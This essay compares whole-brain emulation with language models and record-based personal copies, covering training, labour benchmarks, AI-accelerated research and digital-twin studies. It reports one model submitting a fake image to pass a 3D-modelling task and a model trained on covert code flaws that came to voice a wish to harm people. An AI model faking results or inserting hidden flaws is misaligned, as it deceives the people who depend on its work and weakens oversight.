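Tyler calls the brain's design awful and compares its wiring to a telephone network that connects callers directly to each other with separate cables. This is unfair as a criticism of the brain, which runs on about 20 watts, whereas the 20,000 chips would use around 14 megawatts. It applies better to an emulation, which would run a design suited to living cells on hardware built for something else. About four-fifths of the brain's neurons are in the cerebellum, which is best known for coordinating movement, and an emulation's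 owner would have to pay to run those neurons even if it only did accounting.

### Machines that are people

Tyler's last objection is political. Tyler thinks humans like to enslave their machines and will not accept machines that are people. Humans will deny these machines the vote and equal rights, and the result will resemble apartheid, with humans eventually living as parasites on the machines' work. Tyler even sees an advantage in this, because it might keep humans viable for longer and make the transition smoother.

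Emulations could still be important even if they had few rights. Employers have often relied on workers with few rights, and in Tyler's own forecast the second-class machines do the work. A ban would be a bigger obstacle. Emulation, unlike engineered AI, requires scanning a brain, which destroys it. Killing a volunteer to scan them would be a crime almost everywhere, so the first subjects would probably have to be people who had already died.

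Uploads would have some political advantages, though. They would remember being citizens, and some would have living relatives and savings to pay for lawyers. Voters who hoped to be uploaded themselves would have a reason to protect them. Countries would probably adopt different rules, and a ban in one might move the work to another. The objection is a reason to expect conflict and perhaps delay, but it is little help in predicting whether emulation or engineered AI would come first.

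### When a cheaper machine is no substitute

Most of Tyler's arguments assume that people want a machine to get something done. They are strong arguments about which kind of machine intelligence will arrive first and which will be used for labour, mainly because of what language models can now do and how little they cost. But a cheaper machine is no use to someone who wants to go on living if that machine is somebody else, or nobody. The aircraft analogy has the same limit, because an aeroplane is better than a bird for crossing the Atlantic but can't replace a particular bird that someone wants back.

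Cost still matters to a person who hopes to continue as an emulation. At $40,000 an hour, a year of life would cost about $350 million. If the price halved every two years, it would fall to about $43,000 after 26 years, and a well-preserved brain could last that long. Companies can also try to sell preservation before emulation works, as Nectome hopes to do, so the lack of an intermediate product is less of a problem for this purpose.

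Safety work might need so few emulations that their price would hardly matter. Running emulations of thirty trusted people continuously would cost about $10.5 billion a year at djbinder's rate. No law firm would pay that for thirty lawyers, but it is a small fraction of what companies spend on AI, and a government might pay it if the thirty could prevent a catastrophe. Tyler argues that emulation is unsafe because humans get angry too easily and sometimes have psychotic breaks. Whether these traits would make emulations more dangerous than an engineered AI depends on how the two kinds of mind behave, which cannot be inferred from arguments about aircraft or funding.

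## Machines that learn from human language

Language models now do much of the work that Hanson expected emulations to do, and building them did not require scanning brains. Developers first train a neural network to predict human text (pre-training), then adjust it to answer questions and complete tasks (post-training).

### Predicting the next word

Pre-training begins with a network whose billions of numerical settings are random. The training program feeds in a passage, and the network assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. The program then calculates how to change each setting slightly to make the actual next token more probable, makes those changes, and repeats the process over trillions of tokens.

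The number that this process reduces is the loss. For a passage of *T* tokens, it is

*L* = −(1/*T*) Σₜ ln *p*(*x*ₜ | *x*₁, …, *x*ₜ₋₁)

where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next, given all the tokens before it.

Suppose a passage begins "The ice melted because the room was" and ends "warm that day", with each word a single token. A model gives the last three words probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.8. The negative logarithms are 0.69, 2.30 and 0.22, so the average loss on those words is 1.07. Another model has learned grammar but not that heat melts ice. It gives "warm" a probability of only 0.05 and the other two words the same probabilities as before, so its average loss is 1.84. A model that captures some physics will therefore have a lower loss, even though the formula for the loss contains no physics.

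The same pressure applies to other kinds of knowledge. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, give the example of a page with a partly worked solution to 347 × 28. No model can memorise every possible product, so predicting the rest of the working reliably requires a method for multiplication. Looking several moves ahead helps a model predict the next move in a written chess game, because good players chose their moves that way. According to *How LLMs are and are not myopic*, training also rewards calculations early in a text that help predict later words, so a model can prepare for more than the next word.

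Much of what people write also depends on what they believe and want. Marks and colleagues at Anthropic describe a story that one of the company's models helped write before any post-training. In the story, Linda asks her former colleague David for a reference, not knowing that he wants the same job, and he writes a lukewarm one. To continue such a story plausibly, a model has to keep track of what each character knows and wants.

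### Going beyond what people wrote

A model trained only to predict text tends to repeat common mistakes, because when most people get something wrong, the wrong answer is the most probable continuation. Similarly, a pre-trained model may be able to write excellent code but often produce mediocre code, because mediocre code is common.

Reinforcement learning, one of the main methods of post-training, rewards results instead. In one common version, a model makes several attempts at a problem and a program grades them. Suppose it tries eight times to prove a theorem, and a proof checker accepts two of the attempts. If a success scores 1 and a failure 0, the average is 0.25. Training then weights each attempt by its score minus the average, so the steps in the two successful attempts become more probable, with a weight of 0.75, and the steps in the other six become less probable, with a weight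 of −0.25. Nobody needs to have written the proof already, so the method can reward a proof that no human has found.

Machine learning can work even without human examples. In 2017 Silver and colleagues started with random networks and trained them to superhuman strength at chess, shogi and Go without showing them any human games.

Researchers disagree about how much new ability reinforcement learning gives a language model. Marks and colleagues report that many developers think post-training mostly draws out abilities that pre-training has already produced. Guo and colleagues found some support for this in 2025, when language models struggled to learn encryption schemes that were rare in their training text. But in the same year, Donoway and colleagues found that small models seemed to learn to solve difficult chess puzzles from scratch. Even if the developers are mostly right, a model could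 surpass every individual writer it learned from by combining methods that no one person knew all of.

### Why text was easier to get than a brain

Brain scanning would have to recover a person's knowledge from tissue, and nobody can yet tell from the structure of most neurons how strongly they affect each other. Writers have already put a great deal of knowledge, for other reasons, into a form that computers can read. Ten trillion words, at about six bytes each, take up 60 terabytes. Images of one human brain would take up at least 2 zettabytes, more than 30 million times as much, and would cover only one person's knowledge.

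Text also has the clean digital layer that Richard Jones said the brain lacks. A letter is an *a* or an *o* whatever the font, so a program can ignore the physical details of the ink. Developers of language models therefore started from a level of description that human culture had already simplified.

Text is a poor source for some skills, because people rarely write down their abandoned drafts or how they can tell at a glance that a page layout looks wrong. A faithful emulation of a designer would include such skills. A language model has to get them from practice or from other data such as images, and practice works best where attempts can be graded reliably. Proof checkers can grade a proof and automated tests can grade much of a program, but no program can yet reliably predict whether a client would accept an architectural drawing.

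### Mathematics, paid work and AI research

Mathematics suits the models well because it has a large written literature and its results can be graded reliably. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the new version of the company's AI, Claude, took 30 hours to put the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check. The same model solved two open problems in the physics of black holes.

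Paid work is a broader test. The Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI introduced in October 2025, gives AI agents real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Human judges compare each result with a professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026) reports that the 240 projects took professionals an average of 28.9 hours each. When the index began, the best agent completed 2.5% of them acceptably. By July 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 16.1%, and in November Anthropic reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2.

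Some of this rise came from how testers ran the models. In the July round, a second agent played a demanding client and sent work back for correction, and Fable 5 could spend up to $150 on a project while its rivals could spend $50. The scores are therefore a less exact measure of the underlying model, but this matters less for the question of labour, since an employer can use the same arrangement.

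AI is also speeding up the development of better AI. METR, a testing organisation, spent eleven weeks examining research at Anthropic between August and October 2026. It concluded that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's tentative estimate that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. If both figures are right, Anthropic would be improving its models at about 1.2 times the old pace without AI's contribution to the speed-up.

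The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's two possible explanations for the lower figure. The earlier scores of Anthropic's models may have been too low, or the company may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning.

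AI appears to be speeding up AI research, but the size of the effect is less clear. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed its early-warning threshold for automated research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a projection by the writer Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and research there is plausibly almost fully automated by the end of that year. Todd's projection extends a trend from one company, and such trends can stop when the remaining tasks are harder than the earlier ones.

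### The work that models still fail at

A score of 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index means nearly six projects in ten still fail. The failures can also be hard to detect. In one 3D modelling task, GPT-5.5 submitted a fake image of the finished object, and judges could discover this only by opening the model file. When the index's developers tried using AI judges, the AI judges overestimated GPT-5.5's success rate almost threefold. METR measures progress on the assumption that tasks which take people longer are harder for AI. This works well for coding, but 新智元 reports that it does not hold for the projects in the index.

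A tool that usually fails can still displace a good deal of labour. Suppose a firm gives every project to the AI first, spends two hours checking each result, and has a person redo the failures from scratch. If 58.7% of projects fail and the failed ones take a person the average 28.9 hours, each project takes 2 + 0.587 × 28.9, or about 19 hours of human time, which saves about a third of the hours. The saving would shrink if checking took longer, and a fake result that passed the check could cost more than the whole project.

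The research group Epoch AI has tested models on its own employees' work, including graphic design and planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) found that the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. It suggests that ordinary benchmarks make AI look more useful than it is because the benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to grade and developers sometimes train for the test. Newer versions did not change the main result. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

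Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) find in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. A high score may overstate what a model can do in an office, and a test on which the best models already score near the maximum may not register further progress.

The models' failures at real work are good evidence that the transition to machine intelligence is incomplete, but they give emulation no advantage over the language-based route. No emulation can yet attempt any project in the index. Emulation could overtake engineered AI only if the remaining tasks delayed engineered AI for long enough.

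### Predictors, imitators or cultural technologies

Yudkowsky argued in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) that learning from people need not limit language models to imitating them, because predicting text can be much harder than writing it. Someone who picks the primes 7 and 13 can write "91, 7, 13" after one easy multiplication, but a model given only "91" has to factor it to predict the rest. Factoring becomes practically impossible when the primes are very large, though multiplying them is still easy. A scientist reporting an experiment only has to copy down the result, but a model would have to predict it. Human mistakes are also hard to predict, because doing so requires working out both the right answer and how the writer would get it wrong.

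Yudkowsky concluded that the training task is harder than being a human, and that it would be surprising if models that became good at it thought like humans. Several people who replied to the post accepted part of this. One objection was that humans fall short of perfection at most of what they do, so their inability to score perfectly on this task is little evidence of what a real network will achieve. Another was that a fact about the training task does not establish what kind of system the training produces. A later reply added that developers were by then using much more than human text in training, so the case of a pure text predictor was mostly of theoretical interest.

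These objections do not refute the narrower claim that training on text continues to reward improvement after a model reaches human level. Whether the resulting network reasons as people do is a separate question, and researchers have to examine the network's internal workings to answer it.

*Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* makes the same distinction in reply to people who dismiss language models as mere predictors. Evolution selected humans for survival and reproduction, but a person doing arithmetic is not thinking about either. The essay describes work by Anthropic researchers on how Claude predicts where a line of text will break. The model tracks its position in the line with a helix-like pattern in six dimensions, and compares positions by something like rotation. Nobody designed this method or could have guessed it from the training task.

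The essay also notes that many neuroscientists think brains learn partly by predicting their next sensory input. If so, brains and language models may learn in similar ways. That would still fall well short of emulation, because two systems can learn from the same kind of task and end up solving problems by different methods.

Other scholars think it is a mistake to compare large models with minds at all. Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, argue that people should view the models mainly as a new way for humans to use information that other humans have gathered. Farrell and Shalizi develop the idea in *AI as Social Technology*, comparing the models to libraries, languages, markets and bureaucracies. They call it a category error to think of the models as self-motivated agents in the making.

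This view explains well why the language-based route worked, since the models began with what writers had accumulated over centuries. The comparison with libraries fits less well now that models do new work, because no library contained the answers to the two open problems about black holes. Markets are a better comparison, since a market can produce a price that no trader worked out. But the scholars mainly reject the idea that models are self-motivated, and a system can complete a 30-hour project without motives of its own.

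Marks and colleagues wrote a message in which a user tosses a coin to decide whether to give Claude Sonnet 4.5 a harmless probability puzzle or a request to help poison a city's water. The message breaks off just before the result. When the model continued the user's message, the coin landed on the side for the puzzle 88% of the time and on the side for the poisoning 1% of the time. Across many such messages, the version without post-training usually gave the two outcomes about equal probability. So post-training had given the model something that works like a preference, and it affected the text even when the model was not writing as the assistant. This is some evidence against a pure library view, but a bias in one sentence falls far short of showing that the model is an agent with plans.

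### Characters without an original

Marks and colleagues offer an explanation for why many users find AI assistants strikingly human. During pre-training, a model learns to imitate a huge range of characters, including real people, fictional people and fictional robots. Post-training then selects and refines one of them, which they call the Assistant. In its *persona selection model*, a shorter account of the same theory, Anthropic says that human-like behaviour seems to be the default and that it would not know how to train an assistant that wasn't human-like.

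Some of the evidence is that the models sometimes talk as if they were human. When asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 referred to "our ancestors" and "our biology". Another Claude model, running a vending machine business, told a customer that it would deliver the goods in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. It is hard to see why anyone would have trained a model to say this, but a human shopkeeper might say it.

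The theory also explains some odd training results. When researchers trained a model to slip security flaws into code, it began to say in unrelated conversations that it wanted to harm people. This did not happen when the user in the training examples asked for the flaws. Both versions taught the model the same programming, but a programmer who secretly adds flaws is probably malicious, while one who adds them on request may have a good reason, such as teaching a class.

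Researchers have found related evidence inside the networks. Patterns of activity that represent sarcasm in ordinary human text also make the Assistant sarcastic when researchers strengthen them. Lu and colleagues found a pattern that distinguishes the Assistant from other characters and existed before post-training, when it seemed to represent helpful professionals. But the patterns that carry over from human text may be the easiest to find, so this research could make the models look more human than they are. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that risk, and think the theory could become less accurate as developers do more post-training.

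The models also make mistakes that few people would make. Some have ranked 9.11 above 9.9 while solving much harder problems correctly. Marks and colleagues compare this to an author who gets a fact wrong and so has a character repeat the error. That is a reasonable defence of their theory, but the decisive difference from emulation is that a model can portray a human-like character through a process that fails in quite different places from a human brain.

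### Is a language model an upload of humanity?

Some people go further and describe language models as rough uploads of humanity as a whole. There is something to this, because the models' knowledge, and apparently much of their character, came from human beings. But an upload copies one particular individual, and an ordinary language model learns to predict many writers at once. For a text so far, *c*, the best possible prediction of the next word *x* is

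*p*(*x* | *c*) = Σₐ *p*(*a* | *c*) *p*(*x* | *a*, *c*)

where *a* runs over everyone who might have written the text. The first term is the chance that it was this writer, and the second is the chance that this writer would continue with *x*.

A good language model learns to infer what sort of person is writing, because this improves its predictions. Suppose a text is equally likely to come from either of two writers. After "In the morning I drink", one writes "tea" nine times in ten and the other once in ten. The best prediction for "tea" is then 50%, which matches neither writer. If an earlier sentence is four times as likely to have come from the tea drinker as from the other writer, the chance that she is the writer rises to 80%, and the prediction for "tea" rises to 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 74%. With enough context, a model can sound much like one of the writers, and developers can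 build on this to imitate a chosen individual.

An upload would have one person's habits and memories, and the memories would have influenced each other over a lifetime. It would prefer tea if the original did. A language model has to work out whose habits to follow, and it can argue for and against the same law in successive paragraphs, each time as convincingly as a sincere supporter. That ability is useful to a lawyer, but it would be surprising in a copy of a person's mind.

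"Humanity" is also too broad. The models learn from people whose words reached the training data, which leaves out most people who ever lived and gives prolific writers far more weight than those who wrote little. Even a perfectly balanced collection would record what people wrote rather than what went on in their brains. By Sandberg and Bostrom's definitions, a language model is at most a simulation of human writing, and it no longer quite fits that description after reinforcement learning.

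None of this makes much difference for labour. In *Welcome to the decade of Em*, Ozyrus (April 2023) predicted that fleets of language-model agents would fill the role Hanson had given to emulated workers, starting in marketing departments. Ozyrus expected this within a few years, which was too soon for most jobs, but was right that language models rather than emulations would compete for them.

Unlike a whole-brain emulation, a language model does not continue the life of anyone whose writing it learned from. A woman who kept a blog for twenty years may have changed a model slightly, as she may have changed some of her readers, but if she dies, her memories and plans do not continue in the model.

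## Copying a person from records

Someone who wanted more than a trace of that blogger could give a language model her whole blog, her letters and her answers to several hundred questions, and tell it to reply as she would. People collected records like these long before software could do much with them.

### Questionnaires and mindfiles

Bainbridge (2006), a sociologist, described two ways to move a personality into a computer. One maps the connections between a brain's neurons, and the other, which he called behavioural, records a person's words, actions and physical reactions. He suspected that brain scanning would produce no usable copy until the technology was nearly perfect, because one connection might mean nothing without a model of all the others. Behavioural copies could start out crude and improve. He also noted that researchers could already record some aspects of a personality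 much better than they could reproduce them. He thought this was good news for people likely to die soon, since they could be recorded now and reproduced later.

Nobody can record everything, so Bainbridge suggested ways to choose what to record. For a narrow purpose, such as preserving a professional's expertise or a dancer's movements, only the relevant part of the person needs to be recorded. People who hope for some kind of immortality should start with whatever they identify with. If that is their values and beliefs, for instance, they can record them in interviews and questionnaires.

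Martine Rothblatt set up two free websites, CyBeRev and later LifeNaut, where anyone could assemble a "mindfile" of diaries, photographs, videos and questionnaire answers. Software that could turn a mindfile into a mind is called "mindware". Ruben Novoa reports in Terasem's *Journal of Personal Cyberconsciousness* (2025) that the two sites merged in 2024 and still use expanded versions of Bainbridge's questionnaires. Novoa thinks a person can build a strong mindfile in about five years at twenty minutes a day, or roughly 600 hours. He writes that no true mindware exists yet, and hopes researchers will build it by combining language models with older computer models of human thinking.

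In *Survival as a Digital Ghost*, the philosopher Steinhart (2007) described a similar pair of parts, a "diary" and an "animator". The weakest animator would only use the diary to answer questions, and the strongest would simulate the person's whole body and brain. An intermediate one would start with a generic model of human psychology and tune it with the diary. This is close to how today's copies work, although Steinhart expected the animator of 2026 to run on hand-built symbols and logic. He also described a personalised Turing test, in which a friend or relative exchanges typed messages with either the person or the copy and tries to tell which it is.

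In what Chalmers calls reconstructive uploading, a superintelligent AI would rebuild a person from records. He thought this might work because human minds can differ only within certain limits, so even modest records would rule out many possibilities. He was less sure that our successors would bother to reconstruct everyone. He joked that he was writing about AI and uploading in the hope that they would bring him back to prove him wrong.

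### Making a sideload

Turchin (2024), in *Sideloading*, did not wait for superintelligence. He took the word from Greg Egan's novel *Zendegi*, in which a man who expects to die builds a model of himself to help his son, and keeps testing and adjusting it. Turchin's version needs only an ordinary language model that can read a very long prompt. The process has four steps:

1. The person writes a list of at least 100 facts, and preferably 500, ranked by how well they predict behaviour. Age, birthplace and native language come near the top, while the name of a school literature teacher comes far down.
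2. Less important memories go into a separate file, each with a date and place. A third file holds chat logs, as examples of how the person talks.
3. A general prompt, which Turchin calls the prompt-loader, gives the model about thirty rules for using these files. It also sets a scene and tells the model to write the character's thoughts and actions as well as speech.
4. The person questions the copy, adds facts where it is wrong, adds rules such as "be less rude" where it sounds wrong, shows some answers to friends, and repeats.

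The ranking matters because the model takes everything in its prompt into account for every answer, so a trivial memory in the main list would keep turning up in conversation. Software searches the memory file only for passages related to the question, somewhat as people recall most of their past only when something prompts them. Turchin recommends setting the scene on an ordinary day when a friend calls. If the prompt says that the character has just been resurrected, the drama affects the answers more than the character's personality does.

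By summer 2024 Turchin's list of facts had grown to about 300,000 tokens, and his memory file, mostly fifteen years of diaries, to about 800,000. After a month's work he judged that the copy got 70% of facts right, captured 20% of his "vibe", and produced almost no original insights. These ratings are weak evidence, because he was judging his own copy and only two friends saw samples. The failures he lists are more informative. The copy was often more vulgar than he is, apparently because the model's stereotype of men of his age and nationality outweighed what he had told it. When questions became difficult, it tended to revert to an AI assistant and show knowledge he does not have.

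In a more independent test that Turchin also cites, Schwitzgebel and colleagues trained the older model GPT-3 further on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's writings, then asked people to pick out Dennett's real answers from the model's. Experts did better than chance, but ordinary readers did not. A copy that passes Steinhart's test with an acquaintance can therefore still fail it with a close colleague.

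Gwern's *Guardian Angels* (2026) argues that prompts alone will never be enough to copy a person. On this view, a prompt mostly helps a model locate what it learned in training, so adding more examples to the prompt does little if the training did not cover the person well. Gwern reports that GPT-5.5 Pro imitates Gwern's writing worse than GPT-3 did in 2020, despite being far more capable and having seen much more of that writing, and blames post-training for the decline.

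The proposed remedy is to keep retraining the model on everything the person writes and does, and to have it ask the person questions. A developer could train several slightly different versions of the model and find questions for which they predict different answers. Those questions are the most useful to ask, and each answer becomes new training data. Gwern planned a first prototype for summer 2026, using about a gigabyte of text that includes over a million chat messages. It would be scored on how well it predicts recent comments left out of its training data.

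Turchin and Gwern are also trying to copy different things. For Turchin, one of the main measures of success is whether the copy knows facts about his life. Gwern defines a person by values, preferences and personality and explicitly leaves out autobiographical memories, so a copy could succeed without knowing anything about Gwern's schooldays.

### What two hours of interviewing adds

*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known experiment in copying ordinary people. An AI interviewer talked to over 1,000 American adults for about two hours each about their life stories and views on society. The team then gave each transcript to a language model and told it to answer the General Social Survey, a long-running questionnaire, as that person. The model matched people's original answers 85% as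 often as they did themselves when they retook the survey two weeks later. Because people often change their answers, the share the model got right was lower than the widely quoted 85%.

The current version of the study covers 1,052 people and uses a much newer model, Claude Opus 5.5. It also includes the baselines needed to interpret such a figure.

| Basis for predicting a person's answers | Answers matched |
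|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| The sample's most common answer to each question | 59.3% |
| Age, gender, race, politics and similar details | 60.4% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| The person's other survey answers | 69.3% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

The interview score is 87% of the retest score, but a method that predicts the most common answer for everybody reaches 75%. A fairer measure is how much of the gap between that method's score and the retest score the records close. The interview closes half of it, the interview and survey together close two-thirds, and basic demographic details close about a twentieth. So the model learned a good deal about individuals from their own accounts.

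Some of this came from finding answers in the transcript and some from inference. Park and colleagues removed survey questions that overlapped substantially with the interview, but the transcripts still contained the answers to about one in ten of the remaining questions, and evidence from which the model could infer an answer for about four in ten. For example, a participant who mentions being enrolled in school probably has no supervisor at work.

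The records did not help the model predict choices involving real money. Participants played five economic games, with decisions such as how much to share with a stranger. On a scale from 0 to 1, the model's average error was 0.27 with demographic details and 0.29 with the interview and survey. Predicting the average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28, while people's own choices two weeks later differed from their first ones by 0.21. The interviews seem to have captured what people say about themselves better than what they do when generosity costs them money.

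### Average answers and individual people

The largest test of copies in new situations comes from Columbia University. Researchers there had built Twin-2K-500, a public dataset of 2,058 Americans' answers to over 500 questions about their personality, reasoning and economic preferences. Models given these answers in their prompts are called digital twins. According to *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement* (2026), the first twins were 71.7% accurate on held-back questions, about 88% of the accuracy with which people matched their own earlier answers when retested. The twins reproduced about half of the behavioural effects the researchers checked.

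Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, invited people from the same sample to take part in 19 new studies, on subjects such as hiring algorithms and sharing misinformation, and put the same questions to their twins. For each answer, the team calculated

accuracy = 1 − |person's answer − twin's answer| / range of the scale

If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the twin's accuracy is 1 − 1/6, or 0.83. Over 161 outcomes, the twins averaged 0.748, and models given only 14 demographic details averaged 0.746. The hundreds of extra answers the twins had about each person made no measurable difference to accuracy. A model given no personal information averaged 0.734, and random answers averaged 0.629.

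They did make the twins slightly better at telling people apart. Across people, the correlation between the twins' answers and the humans' averaged 0.20, compared with 0.145 for twins given only demographic details. If answers follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.20 means the twins would put two randomly chosen people in the right order about 56% of the time, where chance would give 50%.

Two methods can be equally accurate even if one's predictions correlate better with people's answers. Peng and colleagues give the example of two similar people who rate their feeling of lacking control at 2 and 4 out of 7. A model using demographics might predict 3 for both, while their twins might predict 3 and 5. Every prediction is off by one point, but only the twins' predictions put the two people in the right order.

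Correlation can also mislead, depending on what the researchers compare. Suppose Anna rates holidays, her job and going to the dentist at 7, 4 and 1, while Ben rates them at 6, 5 and 2. A model with no information about either of them predicts 6.5, 4.5 and 1.5 for both. Across the three questions, its predictions correlate at over 0.98 with Anna's answers and with Ben's, because most people prefer holidays to going to the dentist. Yet its predictions don't show which of them likes their job more. Peng and colleagues say that Park's team calculated its correlations across questions this way. That probably explains a strange result in the current version, where predictions from demographics alone correlate at 0.73 with people's personality scores but are no closer to those scores than predicting the average for everyone would be.

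The Columbia twins also varied less than the real people on 154 of 164 outcomes, and their answers were closer to those of a model with no personal information than to those of the people they were meant to copy. They were also too accurate, tending to answer factual questions perfectly. They showed the usual human bias toward a preselected option on a classic test but not on a new test of the same bias, which suggests that the model's training data included descriptions of the classic experiment.

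Better models may solve part of the problem. In Park and colleagues' newer experiment, Claude Opus 5.5 with the interview and survey matched the real person on 73% of answers and its own generic answer on 64%, which reverses the Columbia pattern. But Peng and colleagues tried several models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and never got the average correlation above 0.232. The questions probably matter too. The General Social Survey asks about religion, family and politics, which people had just discussed for two hours, while many of the Columbia studies put people in situations their earlier answers hardly covered.

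Other recent work also finds that success in one area does not carry over to another. *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins*, an August 2026 study, used the same dataset to learn which of a person's survey answers predict what they will buy. The method worked for new people and new products within that pricing task, but the evidence does not extend to other kinds of question. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) had models estimate people's personality scores from their writing. Most estimates were close to what the models would have guessed about anyone. GPT-4 was the clearest exception, but only for some traits.

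A copy of someone who has talked at length about her opinions can predict her answers to other opinion questions much better than her age and politics can. There is little evidence yet that it can predict what she would do in a situation unlike any in her records. This limit may not matter to a market researcher who mostly needs averages, but it matters a great deal to a family that wants to ask a dead mother for advice about a problem she never faced.

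### The memory that nobody wrote down

Memory is a harder test than opinion, because other people's memories are a poor guide to a person's own. In the earlier diary example, someone asks the model about a childhood event that the diary never mentions.

Suppose the diary's writer started it at twenty and never described how she learned to swim, but did mention that she grew up beside a lake and that her father loved fishing. If her grandson asks the copy who taught her, it will probably describe her father, the lake and the cold water. In fact, an aunt taught her at a public pool. The copy's story may well be the most likely one given the diary, and the grandson couldn't tell from its wording that it was false.

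When asked what it would say to his readers, Turchin's sideload replied that he had been thinking about the risks of AI since the 1990s, which is untrue. Turchin also asked the model to predict a fact about him that was missing from his list. The results were "rather plausible but generic", as one would expect if the model filled the gaps with what is typical of similar people.

He partly defends such inventions. People also make false claims confidently, so a model that does the same might imitate them better. But if the swimmer wrongly remembered her father teaching her, the mistake would come from her own life. Perhaps he told the story so often that she came to picture it, and she would keep telling it the same way. The copy's mistake comes from the lives of strangers, and the copy might name her father one day and a school instructor the next.

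Telling the model to admit ignorance would help, and Turchin's prompt already asks for a confidence rating from 1 to 10 with each answer. But the grandson would then hear "I don't remember", which is safer but still wrong about his grandmother, who remembered her aunt well. Steinhart noticed the opposite problem, that a diary may describe events its writer later forgot. A realistic copy of the writer at seventy would therefore have to ignore some of the diary.

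The best remedy is to ask her while she is alive, as Turchin and Gwern propose. This works for every memory that somebody thinks to ask about, and a good interviewing program could think of many. But asking may also change what she remembers. Turchin cites research by Chan and colleagues which found that talking to chatbots can give people false memories. For example, if the copy suggested that her father had taught her at the lake, she might agree.

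### How many bits make a person?

A lifetime of speech contains far less information than a brain. In 2007 Matthias Mehl and colleagues had university students wear recorders and estimated that the students spoke about 16,000 words a day. At that rate, a person would speak about 350 million words in sixty years. At six bytes a word, the text would take up 2.1 gigabytes, and because language is repetitive, a good compression program could reduce it to perhaps 0.4 gigabytes.

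For the brain, a common round figure is 100 trillion synapses. In 2015 Tom Bartol and colleagues measured synapses in rat hippocampus and concluded that their sizes could store about 4.7 bits each. If human synapses are similar, the total is

10¹⁴ × 4.7 / 8 ≈ 5.9 × 10¹³ bytes

or about 59 terabytes, nearly 150,000 times as much as the compressed speech. The earlier, more generous figure of 2 petabytes would make the gap about five million to one. And nobody has a recording of everything they ever said. The interviews in Park and colleagues' study averaged 6,491 words. As *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) puts it, every digital twin is a "lossy representation" of a person.

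But most of those terabytes may not be needed to copy what matters about someone. Many synapses do things that are much the same in everyone, such as detecting edges or keeping the body upright. In 1986 the psychologist Thomas Landauer estimated that an adult has learned and retained about a billion bits, or about 0.1 gigabytes. Turchin quotes a higher figure for Landauer's estimate, 1 to 2.5 gigabytes. He thinks a person could usefully write down only about 10,000 pages, or 10 megabytes, and had written about a tenth of that himself.

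A strong general model reduces the requirement further, because it already contains what people have in common. If the model assigns a fact about someone a probability *p*, recording that fact takes −log₂ *p* bits. A yes-or-no answer takes one bit if the model assigns both options equal probability. If the model instead assigns 90% to one option each time, and that option is right 90% of the time, an efficient code needs only about 0.47 bits per answer on average. Gwern suggests that the main differences between people's personalities and moral values might take only kilobits to describe, which is about as much data as the text of this paragraph.

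The experiments give this some support. When Park and colleagues removed 80% of each interview, the model's score on the survey fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. The remaining 1,300 words or so would come to about 12 kilobits if compressed in the same way as the lifetime of speech. At Columbia, a summary a tenth as long as the full set of answers worked about as well. But these results could also mean that the models cannot make good use of the extra material. People's own retest answers still matched their original answers much better than the best copies did, so at least some of what distinguishes individuals was missing or went unused.

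The argument also works much better for personality than for memory. Knowing that a woman is cautious and funny doesn't help anyone guess that her aunt taught her to swim. If the model assigned each such memory a probability of one in 10,000, recording it would take about 13 bits, and a million of them would fit into 1.7 megabytes. The hard part is collecting them, because she may not know she has most of them until something reminds her. At two pages an hour, Novoa's 600 hours would produce 1,200 pages, about an eighth of what Turchin thinks a full record would need. A brain scan could capture memories without her recalling them, but only if researchers could read memories from the tissue, which they cannot yet do.

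### Where the intelligence comes from

An emulation would get both a person's abilities and their individuality from a brain scan. If engineers had emulated Hanson's contract lawyer before anyone had built a capable AI, they would have had a machine that could practise law. A sideload of the same lawyer would use records to reproduce the individual but rely on a general language model for its intelligence. Without that model, engineers would have only the lawyer's documents, so copying a person from records depends on advanced AI rather than creating it.

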